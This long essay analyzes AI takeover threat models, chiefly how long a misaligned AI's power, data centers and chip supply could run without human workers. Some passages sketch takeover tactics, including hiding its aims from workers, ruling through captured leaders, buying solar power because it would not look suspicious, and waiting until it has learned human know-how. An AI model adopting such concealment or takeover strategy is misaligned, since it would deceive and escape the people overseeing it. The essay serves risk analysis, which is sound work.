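### Persuading a few people and controlling millions

An AI would find it much easier to win over a few people than to control everyone whose work it needed. Some arguments for early takeover don't distinguish these tasks carefully enough. The AIs Karnofsky describes might need only a modest number of allies to acquire property and rent servers for them. Keeping up the supply of chips, electricity and spare parts would take far more people, spread over many countries. In Cotra and Lee's debate, Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions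 of people.

A takeover could also damage the supply chain the AI was trying to capture. One LessWrong commenter argued that people greatly underestimate how much industry depends on logistics and how easily even minor disruptions upset it. If fighting closed ports or kept workers at home, an AI might run short of parts even if it won. This makes the quiet takeover in AI 2027 more plausible than an open war, at least for an AI without robots. To succeed, such an AI would have to hide its aims, or at least make them look harmless, for as long as it needed the workers.

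The best response is that an AI would not have to persuade workers one at a time, because companies and governments already organize millions of people to run mines, ports and power grids. An AI that controlled enough of their leaders would control those organizations too, including their payrolls and police. Francisco Pizarro did something similar when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa and gave orders to the empire through him.

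But the emperor was useful to Pizarro because people still obeyed him, and an AI ruling through a president or a chief executive would also depend on people obeying that person. Workers who accepted an order from their government might refuse it if they learned that an AI was behind it and meant them harm, but they would also have to know that others were refusing. The difficulty of controlling a large workforce therefore depends less on its size than on how many people would stop working once they knew the truth. Nobody has a good estimate of that number, and it would probably be different for an AI that had made the workers rich than for one that had attacked them.

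### Losing control before AI is self-sufficient

If an AI can take control before it has robots, people could lose their chance to stop it while it still needs their labor. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo argues that the date to worry about is the "point of no return", when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. He thinks this could come years before milestones such as the deployment of superhuman AGI. An AI would not have to be in charge of anything by then.

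A reader on LessWrong objected that people lose influence gradually, and that treating the loss as a single event obscures this. Kokotajlo's post allows that influence might not disappear in one day, and his later scenario, AI 2027, fits the reader's description well. Officials in the scenario come to rely on Agent-5 over several months, and each new power they give it seems justified by how well it used the previous one. They could refuse its advice at any time, but they would have to do without an adviser they depend on.

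People who expect humans to lose control before any mass killing disagree about whether capable robots would come before or after that loss. Another LessWrong commenter expects the point of no return well before any mass killing, but thinks AI will probably take over only once hundreds of thousands of human-level robots are working in factories, or once it has built tiny machines that could do the same job. If so, tracking the number of capable robots could give people some warning of a takeover. In AI 2027, that warning would come too late because the robot factories expand in the year after people lose control.

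## How long data centers and power supply would run without people

An AI that lost its human workers would have to replace them before its hardware stopped. To see how much time it would have, suppose that all human work stops at once but every building and machine stays intact. Engineers have measured how often chips and cables fail, though nearly always at sites with staff. For power supply there are mostly informal estimates, because nobody has left a modern grid unattended to see what happens. On present infrastructure, electricity would almost certainly fail years before most chips wore out:

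| Time after people stop working | What probably fails | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to a day | Parts of the grid, as supply and demand drift apart | Guess, from well-understood physics |
| One day to a few days | Coal plants, and backup diesel generators at data centers | Informal estimates and typical fuel stocks |
| Days to weeks | Hydroelectric and gas plants, including gas plants at data centers | Informal estimates |
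| Months to a few years | Cooling, network links and power equipment at any site that still has electricity | Guess, since measured failure rates come from staffed sites |
| Five years or more | Most individual accelerators | Measured failure rates, extended by arithmetic |

### Balancing supply and demand

A grid stores almost no energy, so power plants have to produce what customers use at every moment. In North America, generators turn in sync at a speed that produces a frequency of 60 cycles a second. They slow down when customers draw more power than the plants supply and speed up when customers draw less. Governors correct small deviations within seconds by adjusting how much steam, gas or water enters each turbine. If the frequency drifts too far, plants disconnect to avoid damage, which makes a shortage worse.

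Control-room staff deal with the larger swings. They forecast demand, tell plants when to start and stop, and hold some plants in reserve. In February 2021 a winter storm in Texas raised demand for heating while the cold disabled power plants. *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?* (Crump, 2022) explains that the state could not generate enough electricity, so customers had to lose power to bring demand down.

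An AI with access to the control systems could do much of this work, since it is done at screens. Without that help, a grid might get through a mild night on its governors alone. But demand rises every morning, and eventually a large plant would trip with nobody to call up a replacement. In a thought experiment about a zombie outbreak, National Geographic estimates that fossil-fuel plants would trip within 24 hours if their fuel supply stopped, and that voltage would then start to drop along the grid. This is not an engineering study, but it is hard to see why the grid would last much longer.

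### Whether fuel could last

Coal plants often keep several weeks' supply in a pile outside, but workers push it onto the conveyors with bulldozers. Without them, a plant could run out of fuel in about a day, once it had burned the coal in the bunkers that feed the boiler. Gas plants store almost no fuel and rely on pipelines, where compressor stations keep the gas moving. According to The Straight Dope's *When the zombies take over how long till the electricity fails*, a gas plant would have fuel for as long as the pipeline held its pressure, and most hydroelectric plants would last days or weeks unattended.

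A nuclear reactor normally shuts down when it loses its connection to the grid, and it needs licensed operators to start again. If the grid failed on the first day, most reactors would shut down that day, even though they can run for 18 to 24 months between refuelings.

An AI might try to make fuel last by cutting off power to everyone else. Data centers use only a few percent of the electricity on most grids, and after a catastrophe nobody would need the rest. A 360-megawatt gas plant, the size Cleanview gives for the one at Abilene, burns roughly 80 million cubic feet of gas a day. Underground stores in the United States usually hold more than 3 trillion cubic feet by late autumn, enough to run that plant for about a century. However, the gas would reach the plant only while the compressors and valves along the way kept working. Coal supplies are harder to make last, because coal saved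 at one plant stays there unless somebody moves it.

Other customers' heaters, refrigerators and pumps would keep drawing power after their owners died, so the AI would have to disconnect them. Doing this quickly is dangerous. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centers to switch to backup power at nearly the same moment, which removed about 1,500 megawatts of demand. Frequency and voltage rose, and operators had to bring the voltage down. The grid kept running, but the lost demand was well under 1% of the load on the interconnected eastern system.

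Losing nearly all of the load at once would be far worse. Turbines would speed up, power plants would shut down automatically, and long lines carrying little power would push voltages higher. Excess voltage set off the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. Plants disconnected to prevent damage, and the voltage climbed further as they did.

An AI that controlled the grid could avoid this by disconnecting customers in small blocks and shutting down plants to match the lower demand. It would then have less to coordinate, with only a few plants feeding a few data centers. But losing one plant out of five is much harder to make up for than losing one out of five hundred. Such a network could run for a long time without refueling if the AI had set it up in advance and nothing on it broke.

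### Repairing lines and restarting a dead grid

Without maintenance, some part of the power grid would break before long. Line crews replace poles, insulators and transformers, and they cut back trees. In August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees, starting a cascade of failures that cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Without crews to repair the lines, a single bad storm could permanently disconnect a data center from the grid.

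Most power plants need electricity to start their own pumps, fans and controls, so operators restart a dead grid from a "black start" plant, usually a hydroelectric station or a small turbine that can start from a battery or a diesel engine. They send its power to a larger plant so that it can start too. They reconnect customers in small blocks, because adding too many at once would drag down the frequency and stop the plants again. Once several areas have power, operators match their frequencies and join them.

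After a blackout, staff visit substations to inspect equipment and reset what they can't operate remotely. The batteries that power the switches there may last only hours. In the 2025 blackout, Spain had full crews and help from the French and Moroccan grids, but restoring its transmission network still took until about four the next morning. An AI could direct the whole restoration, but without robots or workers it could not reset a switch after the battery had died, so its first general blackout would probably be permanent.

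### Power on site

Data centers can avoid some of these problems by generating their own power. If the grid fails, batteries carry the load for a few minutes while diesel generators start. Most sites store a day or two of diesel and rely on trucks for more, so this backup only covers short outages.

A gas plant like Abilene's could run as long as gas arrived and the turbines kept working. Manufacturers of large turbines commonly call for an inspection after about 8,000 hours, or 11 months of continuous running. A turbine might keep running past that point, but a clogged air filter or a faulty sensor could stop it much sooner.

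Solar panels with batteries would probably last longest, because they need no fuel and panels typically lose less than 1% of their output each year. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* notes that companies could already leave the grid by combining gas, solar and batteries, although this would cost more. Supplying Abilene's 1.2 gigawatts from solar alone would take about 4.8 gigawatts of panels at a site where they average a quarter of their rated output, plus about 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries to last through a 16-hour winter night. The inverters, which convert the panels' output for the site's equipment, are the likely weak points because they tend to fail well before the panels do.

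An AI that had lost its human workers would need to run only part of the campus. A tenth of the chips would need about a tenth of the solar panels, and the AI could slow down on cloudy days. An AI planning ahead might therefore favor solar, and this would not look suspicious, because companies have their own reasons to want power that doesn't depend on the grid. Ordinary investment could strengthen the power supply, the weakest part of AI's infrastructure, long before anyone automated a chip fab.

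### What fails inside a data center

Some of the most detailed recent measurements come from Meta. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists 678 unexpected interruptions to a training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Interruptions averaged 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers, and hardware caused 78% of them. The GPUs' high-bandwidth memory accounted for 22.9%, devices on the PCIe connections inside servers for 18%, faulty GPU computation for 7.4%, and network switches and cables for 5.3%.

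Meta's earlier Llama 3 run in 2024 had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026). At eight GPUs per server, that is about 3.8 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, so Meta's rate later fell by roughly 40%. Even so, Salpekar and colleagues put the failure rate for a job on 100,000 GPUs at one every 18 minutes.

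That would end an unattended training run, because all the GPUs work in step and one failure can stop the rest. But an AI trying to survive would not need to train anything. It could run copies of itself on separate groups of machines, so that a failure in one group would leave the others running. Many faults also leave the hardware usable. *Leto* (2026) cites a study of 19 large jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures, and a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting resolved 73%. These figures are too far apart to support a confident estimate of how many failures a restart would fix.

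Studies also disagree about which part of a GPU is least reliable. Memory was the leading cause of interruptions at Meta, but *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) found that memory was more than 30 times as reliable as other GPU hardware. It examined 855 days of records from Delta, a University of Illinois system with 1,168 Nvidia GPUs. The age of the chips may explain part of the difference. Most of Delta's results come from older models, and *Leto* cites a finding that uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent on H100s as on the earlier A100s.

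Delta's machines were available 99.5% of the time, but engineers were on hand to reset GPUs, restart machines and replace parts. One memory error lasted 17 days because no monitoring triggered a reset. An AI could watch for such errors and restart machines remotely. The bigger danger would be faults in shared equipment. None of Delta's eight publicly reported system-wide outages came from a GPU error: three came from the network, two from the file system, two from maintenance, and one from a tornado that disturbed the power supply.

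Most network faults are brief. A "link flap" occurs when a connection drops and comes back, and *Ordered Chaos* (2026) cites reports of 5,000 to 60,000 a day in production AI clusters. With suitable software, they do little harm. In the four training clusters described in *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (2026), very few network failures stopped a job, and fixing flaps was a very low priority. One remaining weak point was the optical transceiver, the part on a server's network card that converts electrical signals into light. If it flapped, the card lost all its connections.

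Permanent network failures are rarer. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from Alibaba, where 0.057% of the links between servers and their switches fail each month. But Teague and colleagues point out that common repairs involve unplugging a transceiver and plugging it back in, or cleaning dust off a fiber. Instead of using pluggable transceivers, companies could build the optics into the same package as the switch chip. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026) cites data from Meta in which built-in optics went about five times as long between failures, though they can't be replaced separately when they fail. At a site with no technicians, the longer time between failures would outweigh that drawback.

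Cooling caused only two of Meta's 678 interruptions, but this is weak evidence about an unattended site because people were maintaining the cooling system throughout. *How to Integrate Digital Twin and Virtual Reality in Robotics Systems?* (2023) cites an estimate that regular preventive maintenance can avoid 30% to 40% of system timeouts caused by infrastructure hardware failures. If the cooling stopped, chips running at full power would overheat and shut down within minutes.

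Some faulty chips keep running but produce wrong answers, a problem that engineers call silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites a Google estimate that this happened every week or two while the company trained its Gemini models. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors and silent corruption to seven machines, after investigations that took from several hours to several days. An AI could do these investigations itself if the corruption had not affected the copies doing them.

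### Repairs by software and robots

Software can already fix many data center network faults without a technician. In April 2018, automated repair software at Facebook fixed 99.7% of failures in rack switches and 75% of those in core network devices, according to *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019). The software alerted technicians to the rest.

Google now uses an AI system to decide which part of a broken machine needs attention. Wen, Markowitz and colleagues (2026) report in *HardwareDx* that each machine has more than 100 replaceable parts. Over 95% of the parts the system flags are faulty, and it catches over 95% of the faulty ones. It has cut downtime on GPU machines by 18.3%. The system prescribes a repair, such as removing a component and reconnecting it, and a technician carries it out. If the machine keeps failing its tests, expert technicians take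 over the diagnosis.

For routine faults, then, Google needs technicians more for physical work than for their judgment. Robots have made less progress than diagnostic software, and Google's technicians were still making the repairs in 2026. *How to Integrate Digital Twin and Virtual Reality in Robotics Systems?* set out an early design for robotic maintenance in 2023, combining robots with virtual reality and a software model of the equipment.

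### How long the chips would last

If accelerators fail at a constant rate of 9% a year and nobody replaces them, the share still working after *t* years is e^(−0.09*t*), which falls to one half after ln 2 / 0.09, or about 7.7 years. Meta's Llama 3 run implies roughly this rate if every fault in a GPU or its memory permanently disabled the chip, which is a pessimistic assumption. Meta's newer figures give a rate of about 3% by the same method, so half the chips would last more than 20 years. That is too optimistic, because a constant rate ignores ageing. For comparison, AI Impacts estimates that a GPU lasts five to seven years.

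Bad machines also account for more than their share of failures. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) describes one machine whose GPUs detached from the system three times in ten months, and warns that such machines are unlikely to recover on their own. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster whose operators cut the daily hardware failure rate from 2% to 0.1% by targeting recurring faults. They also excluded machines that had failed before, because these were more likely to fail again even after repair. An unattended AI could also switch off its worst machines, and the rest might then last longer than the average failure rate suggests.

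However, Wen and colleagues explain that one failed component can disable a whole server, including its working GPUs. An H100 server may hold eight GPUs. If the failure of any one of them disabled the server, the server's failure rate would be 8 × 9%, or 72% a year, and half the servers would be out of service in less than a year. Software that kept the other seven GPUs running would avoid most of this loss. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month at IBM and says many of the failures need repair by the vendor. If those rates apply to whole machines and nobody repaired them, half would be out of service after roughly one to three years.

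Shared equipment matters even more, because one fault can stop thousands of working chips. Suppose that, on average, a site has a power, cooling or network fault every six months that shuts it down until a person fixes it. Without people, the site would have a 14% chance of getting through the first year and about a one in five million chance of lasting 7.7 years. The six-month figure is a guess, but even if such faults were much rarer, the lifetime of individual chips would be almost irrelevant.

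Spare equipment makes a site much more likely to keep running. A site might have ten essential functions, each performed by two units, either of which is enough. If each unit has a 4% yearly failure rate, the chance that both units in a pair fail within 7.7 years is about 7%, and the chance that all ten functions survive is 0.93¹⁰, or about 48%. This estimate assumes that failures are independent, but contaminated coolant or a software bug could disable both units at once. It also assumes that the site was designed to run for years without repair, and the closest real test of such a design took place under the sea.

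### Microsoft's sealed data center

Microsoft's Project Natick put servers in sealed steel capsules on the seabed. Teague and colleagues describe the main trial, which ran near Scotland's Orkney Islands from June 2018 to July 2020. The capsule was 12.2 meters long, lay about 36 meters underwater and held 864 servers in 12 racks. Dry nitrogen replaced the air inside, removing the oxygen and moisture that corrode electronics. Fans and seawater pipes carried away the heat, and a cable brought power and data from shore. When a server failed, it stayed off and other servers took over its work.

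Microsoft's *Project Natick* page reports that its underwater servers failed at one-eighth the rate of a control group on land. TechRadar's *Microsoft's deep sea experiment just revealed some very shocking server data* reports that eight of 855 servers failed, while ITPro gives eight of 864, so fewer than 1% failed in two years by either count. Project lead Ben Cutler suspected that it helped to have nobody there to bump into equipment or pull out a cable. People apparently cause some of the failures they later repair, so failure rates from staffed sites may exaggerate how quickly servers would fail if left alone.

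But Natick tested only the servers and their enclosure, while people on shore kept the power and data flowing. The capsule contained no GPUs and drew 240 kilowatts, or 20 per rack, while some current AI racks draw more than 100. Teague and colleagues also note that nitrogen would not reduce optical failures the way it reduces corrosion in chips. They studied whether a country could hide a large training run underwater, and concluded that power and cooling would be manageable but the need for hands-on network maintenance would be a severe obstacle. A country might get around this by installing many spare links and machines, at considerable cost.

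Microsoft ended the project in 2024. Many observers blamed the difficulty of servicing and upgrading sealed hardware, a concern the project's leader had earlier dismissed. The Chinese company Highlander still operates commercial undersea modules off Hainan, and in May 2026 a partly submerged site near Shanghai was running at 2.3 megawatts.

### Data centers in orbit

A data center in orbit would need neither a grid nor fuel. UA.News' *The Space Race for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that on November 25, 2026, American regulators allowed SpaceX to deploy up to a million computing satellites for its Starmind project. Elon Musk expects launches to begin as early as the third quarter of 2027. Each satellite would carry about 72 Nvidia chips, according to Hively's *SpaceX to use NVIDIA GPUs for its Starmind project* (2026). Jewett's *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working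 With SpaceX* (2026) reports that Nvidia has redesigned its Vera Rubin platform for use in space. Google launched an experimental satellite for its own project, Suncatcher, in October 2026.

The developers of these projects have said little about repair. Tomaswick (2026), in *Robots, Not Astronauts, Will Have to Fix Space Data Centers*, reports that business plans rely on disposable satellites, and argues for modules that robots could swap. Google's *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) leaves reliability and repair in orbit to later experiments.

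Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, estimates the maintenance needs of a one-megawatt cluster with 200 replaceable computing cartridges. He assumes that 12% of the cartridges fail each year. Including pumps, storage, transceivers and other parts, the cluster would need about 70 unplanned repairs a year, plus more than 320 planned replacements to keep the technology up to date. Service robots would spend 560 to 700 hours a year on this work. For about a 99% chance of having enough cartridges for six months between deliveries, the cluster would need 21 spares.

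These failure rates are Turyshev's design assumptions, and nobody has yet measured them in orbit. His robots would have an easier job than a technician on Earth because he designs every cartridge for them to grip and swap. An ordinary server room is full of cables, and he considers both free-form cable routing and major structural repair speculative without human control.

If all human work stopped, such a cluster would use up its spare cartridges within about a year. But at a 12% failure rate, half the original cartridges would still work after almost six years without replacements. In a fleet of separate satellites, each with its own solar panels and cooling, one failure would leave the rest running. Low satellites would eventually run out of propellant and fall, while the highest in SpaceX's plan, at about 1,000 kilometers, could stay up for centuries. An orbital fleet might therefore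 keep an AI running for years after the last power station on the ground had stopped. It could not keep the AI growing, because new satellites would require fabs, rockets and launch crews. Turyshev estimates that even maintaining a one-gigawatt fleet would take 14.5 to 24.7 metric tons of cargo a day.

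## How far chip production depends on people and their know-how

An AI that secured its own power supply would still eventually have to replace its chips as they wore out. To do that, it would have to run a chip industry, and the people who run it today know many things that aren't written in any manual. How much this matters depends on whether an AI could learn or rediscover their know-how before its existing chips failed.

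### From quartz to server

Chip production starts with silicon. Manufacturers purify it, melt it in a crucible and slowly pull out a single large crystal, which they saw into wafers 30 centimeters across. The crucibles have to be made of exceptionally pure quartz, because impurities would leak into the melt. Most of that quartz comes from mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Hurricane Helene shut the mines in September 2024, but they reopened within weeks, and the closure caused no noticeable shortage of wafers.

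The wafers then go to a fab. The Dutch company ASML, which makes the lithography machines that print patterns on wafers, describes the process in its 2025 annual report. One machine deposits a thin film of material on the wafer, and another adds photoresist, a light-sensitive coating. A lithography machine projects the chip's pattern onto the photoresist, and baking and developing fix the pattern in place. Reactive gases etch away the excess material, a beam of ions may adjust the silicon's electrical properties, and the remaining photoresist is removed. The fab repeats this process for each layer of the chip. A finished chip can take six months to make. EMSNow's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab, Eyes 3Q26 Tool Install*, citing Nikkei, says advanced chips now take more than 1,000 steps.

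The finest layers of a chip require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines. ASML's *Our business strategy* explains that each machine fires laser pulses at tiny droplets of tin, 60,000 times a second in the latest commercial models, and the exploding droplets give off the light. Mirrors with more than 100 layers, which ASML developed with the German company Zeiss, direct the light onto the wafer. ASML depends on 5,100 suppliers for about 80% of the materials and parts in its machines.

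Nvidia designs its accelerators, but TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes the processors in them. Memory companies stack thin memory chips and connect them vertically to make high-bandwidth memory. TSMC then mounts processors and memory stacks side by side on a shared base so data can move between them quickly. *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (Shilov, 2026) discusses this packaging method, which TSMC calls CoWoS, among the bottlenecks in the company's expansion. Finally, other contract manufacturers put the accelerators on boards, add power supplies, networking and cooling, and test the finished servers.

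A few companies dominate each stage:

| Stage | Main companies | Main places |
|---|---|---|
| High-purity quartz | Sibelco, The Quartz Corp | North Carolina |
| Silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu, Sumco, GlobalWafers, Siltronic | Japan, Taiwan, Germany |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands, with mirrors from Germany |
| Advanced processors | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, Taiwan, Japan |
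| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron | Taiwan, Mexico, China, United States |

Some of these stages would be harder to take over than others. Many electronics companies could learn to assemble servers, but nobody outside ASML and its suppliers has ever sold an EUV machine. But an AI would need all the stages, including obscure ones that the table leaves out. One of these is the production of advanced photoresist, which is made mostly by Japanese companies and usually keeps for only six months to a year.

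### What people do in an automated fab

In a modern fab, vehicles on overhead tracks carry wafers between machines in sealed pods routed by software, so people rarely carry them. The industry has no standard measure of how automated a fab is, but staffing gives a rough idea of how much work people still do. TSMC's first fab in Arizona employs about 3,000 people, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Can Create Up To 12,000 Jobs In US*.

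In his debate with Cotra, Lee supposes that machines already do most of the routine tasks and that fabs still need people because the machines break. This fits ASML's account of one of its engineers, Edison Alameda, who supports EUV machines in Chandler, Arizona. He starts his day by reading a report on the previous 12 hours' problems. When a machine stops, first-line engineers work on it in the fab while he studies its data remotely and coordinates the repair. He specializes in positioning, the parts that hold and move the wafer and the pattern, and other engineers specialize in other modules. The local team solves about 95% of problems and takes the rest to a regional support network.

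An AI might soon do work like Alameda's remote analysis. The first-line engineers would be harder to replace, because somebody has to open the machine and change the part.

ASML's *Customer support* page lists around 10,000 support staff, more than a fifth of the company's workforce of over 44,000. Service and upgrades brought in €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of ASML's sales, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. When ASML announced plans in early 2026 to cut about 1,700 positions, it said that customer support would continue to grow, according to Evertiq's *ASML plans 1700 job cuts despite record 2025 result and strong outlook* (2026). ASML also keeps spare parts near its customers and fulfills more than 99% of requests for parts within 24 hours. Without these parts, a machine would often stay idle even after its fault had been correctly diagnosed.

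Other people in a fab try to raise its yield, the share of chips that work. At TSMC's Arizona site, a dedicated department looks for defects, reduces them and improves wafer inspection methods, according to TSMC's *YED*, a job advertisement for a yield engineer. Tiny error rates matter because there are so many steps. If each of 1,000 steps ruined 0.05% of the chips, about 61% would survive. Cutting the error rate to 0.01% would raise the yield to 90%. A defect may not show up until hundreds of steps after the one that caused it, so engineers have to work out which machine or setting was responsible.

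Installing equipment is a third source of work. Once the tools are in place, qualifying a production line and increasing its output can take up to a year, according to the Nikkei report. Intel has allowed longer for Fab 62 in Arizona, where it began installing tools in October 2026 and expects mass production by late 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona*. Both estimates assume an experienced workforce.

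### Lee's vanished workers

In a thought experiment about the know-how behind this work, Lee supposes that everyone employed in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving behind the machines and the textbooks. Lee thinks the rest of humanity could quite possibly take decades to restart the fabs.

The history of EUV offers some support. ASML began developing the technology about 25 years ago. Its first prototype, in 2010, produced one watt of EUV light, and ASML didn't reach the 250 watts that chipmakers needed for volume production until 2018. AI Impacts adds that other organizations have found it hard to copy the expertise of the few companies at each stage. ASML still had no competitor in EUV at the end of 2025, despite the rewards for becoming one.

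But inventing a machine is much harder than learning to use one that already works. The survivors would have working machines to take apart, records of their settings, and partly processed wafers showing what each step should produce. They would also know the process worked, so they wouldn't waste years on designs that could never succeed.

ASML has faced a small version of Lee's problem with its PAS 5500, a lithography machine from the early 1990s. Nearly all of these machines are still in use, but some of their electronics are obsolete and the engineers who know them best are retiring. About ten years ago ASML began a program to keep the machines running until at least 2035. Its engineers recover lost documentation, reverse-engineer components, redesign electronics and test whether old and new parts work together. Their work suggests that people can recover lost know-how, though these engineers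 are lithography experts and the PAS 5500 is far simpler than an EUV system.

One of Cotra's two replies to Lee is that AI systems would already have learned the know-how, because companies would have trained them to do the Taiwanese workers' jobs. Lee wonders whether training them would be so profitable. A fab without people would save several thousand salaries, but he sees no clear reason why it would run much faster.

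ASML says that a stopped machine can cost a customer thousands of euros a minute. At €2,000 a minute, a day's stoppage costs nearly €2.9 million, so an AI that diagnosed faults sooner could be worth far more than the wages it saved. Collier, the debate's moderator, said that companies trying to build fabs in the United States complain that they can't find enough trained people, which is another reason to automate. Cotra expects AI companies' demand for chips to put heavy pressure on TSMC to expand, and automation would help it do so. Lee agreed that building more fabs would be profitable, but suspected that the main obstacle might be the difficulty of transferring tacit knowledge to America.

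ASML has already started this kind of automation. It uses AI to predict failures and diagnose faults, its engineers search the company's knowledge base with chatbots, and it is developing AI agents to find the root causes of problems. It is also adopting models, built with the French company Mistral AI, that learn from its source code and documentation. Its lithography systems produce data from more than 100,000 sensors and actuators, which may capture some of what an engineer would otherwise learn from experience. But ASML says that its newer and more complex systems, such as EUV, "still rely heavily on human expertise", and its engineers check the AI's conclusions against physical rules.

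Even if this automation succeeds, each company will hold only part of the knowledge. ASML knows its machines, TSMC knows its process, and the photoresist makers know their chemistry. They guard these secrets from each other as well as from competitors. A misaligned AI would have to obtain all of this knowledge, which might be easier if every company used copies of the same model.

Cotra's other reply is that a sufficiently intelligent AI could relearn chipmaking by reading the textbooks, doing the work badly at first and improving through trial and error. One reader of *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* went further and doubted that people have any knowledge a future AI couldn't recover or recreate, provided the AI could perceive and handle things at least as well as people can. The AI would therefore need good robots or willing workers before it could begin its experiments.

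The experiments would also take time. If a wafer needs six months to become finished chips, an AI could complete only ten attempts in a row in five years. It could learn much faster by processing many wafers in parallel and inspecting them along the way. ASML says its newest electron-beam inspection system can reveal problems up to a month and a half earlier than electrical tests at the end of production. Thinking faster would help an AI plan better experiments and interpret the results, but it would not speed up physical steps such as growing films and baking photoresist.

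The first reply depends on people running the chip industry while AI systems learn from them, so it gives a misaligned AI a reason to wait. Only the second reply would help an AI that had lost the workers before learning their jobs, but it is more speculative because no AI has yet restarted a factory whose workers were gone.

### TSMC's move to Arizona

TSMC's plants in Arizona are the best recent test of how hard it is to move chipmaking know-how. The company announced the plants in 2020. In 2021, American engineers went to Taiwan for 18 months of training, Wccftech reports. TSMC planned to start full production in 2024 but delayed it to 2025. Fortune's *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan in win for U.S. push* (2024) explains that the company couldn't find enough skilled staff to install advanced equipment, and that workers had trouble with safety and management.

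Production went better than the delays might suggest. TSMC dates the start of operations at its Arizona plant to the last quarter of 2024, and by that October early yields were already about four percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. The first fab was contributing to profits by July 2026 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*). That a new plant on another continent matched the original so quickly is evidence against the view that know-how is nearly impossible to move.

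However, TSMC moved many of the people who had the know-how from Taiwan to Arizona. TrendForce, citing Taiwan's CommonWealth Magazine, reports that more than 1,000 Taiwanese engineers went on three-year assignments that were ending in 2026. That would be about a third of the 3,000 workers at the first fab, although the two figures come from different years and may not cover the same group. TrendForce adds that local manufacturing talent is limited, so TSMC may have trouble replacing the engineers.

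Arizona is therefore weak evidence of how long Lee's survivors would need. It shows that experts can pass on their know-how in a few years if they train new staff and work beside them. A misaligned AI could do the same if it kept the experts alive and cooperative. If it had killed them, it would be much closer to Lee's scenario.

The original delay came from a shortage of people who could install the machines, even though TSMC knew its process well. An AI that had absorbed every engineer's tacit knowledge would have faced the same shortage.

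TSMC seems to be getting faster at building fabs in America. TrendForce reports that construction times have fallen from about three years for the first fab to between one and a half and two years, as the company and its suppliers have learned the local rules. The second fab was supposed to open in 2026, slipped to 2027 or 2028, and should now start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks*.

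TSMC's Arizona fabs remain behind its Taiwanese ones in technology. The second Arizona fab will make 3-nanometer chips, while TSMC has been mass-producing the next generation, 2-nanometer chips, in Taiwan since late 2025. A proposed fab in Texas would not make 2-nanometer chips until 2031. Much of the delay could be deliberate rather than a result of know-how being slow to transfer. Taiwan has debated limits on how advanced TSMC's overseas fabs can be, and the company has historically kept its best plants in Taiwan.

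### How long accelerators last

Critics have called AI Impacts' estimate that a GPU lasts five to seven years both too high and too low. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives a range of one to three years. It relies partly on the view of an unnamed Google architect, which Shilov had also reported in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*.

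In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke traced this claim to an anonymous investor who had posted the architect's remark on Twitter, apparently from a paid interview. The architect said that a heavily used GPU would last three years at most, but gave no failure data. Goedecke suspects that such interviews reward people for sounding certain.

He offers better evidence from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. Among GPUs at the bottom of its cabinets, where cooling was best, more than 95% survived three years. After six years, more than 90% had survived in the best positions in that section and more than 60% in the worst. Google has claimed to have eight-year-old AI chips running at full utilization, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia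 introduced in 2020. These companies have an interest in making their hardware look durable, Titan's chips drew less power than today's accelerators, and staff maintained all of these machines. Even so, five years looks like a cautious estimate of how long the chips themselves would last, though random failures of servers, power and cooling could stop them sooner.

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing how long a chip works with how long it is worth running. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a data center short of electricity may replace working chips because new ones earn much more from the same power. In a comparison Goedecke cites, Nvidia's B100 draws twice the power of an A100 but does five times the work, or 2.5 times as much per kilowatt. *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar,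 suggested in late 2025 that the company might need government support for its debts if its best chips proved short-lived.

An AI that couldn't get new chips would keep using its old ones until they broke. It might also get chips that companies had stopped using. Fortune (2025) describes networks that link idle chips in homes, offices and old crypto-mining servers. These networks are slower than a single data center but can be more resilient when machines fail.

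### Getting more work from fewer chips

Suppose every accelerator in an AI's fleet lasts exactly five years and the fleet's ages are evenly spread between zero and five. If replacements stop, only chips that were less than two years old at the start will still work three years later. They make up 40% of the original fleet.

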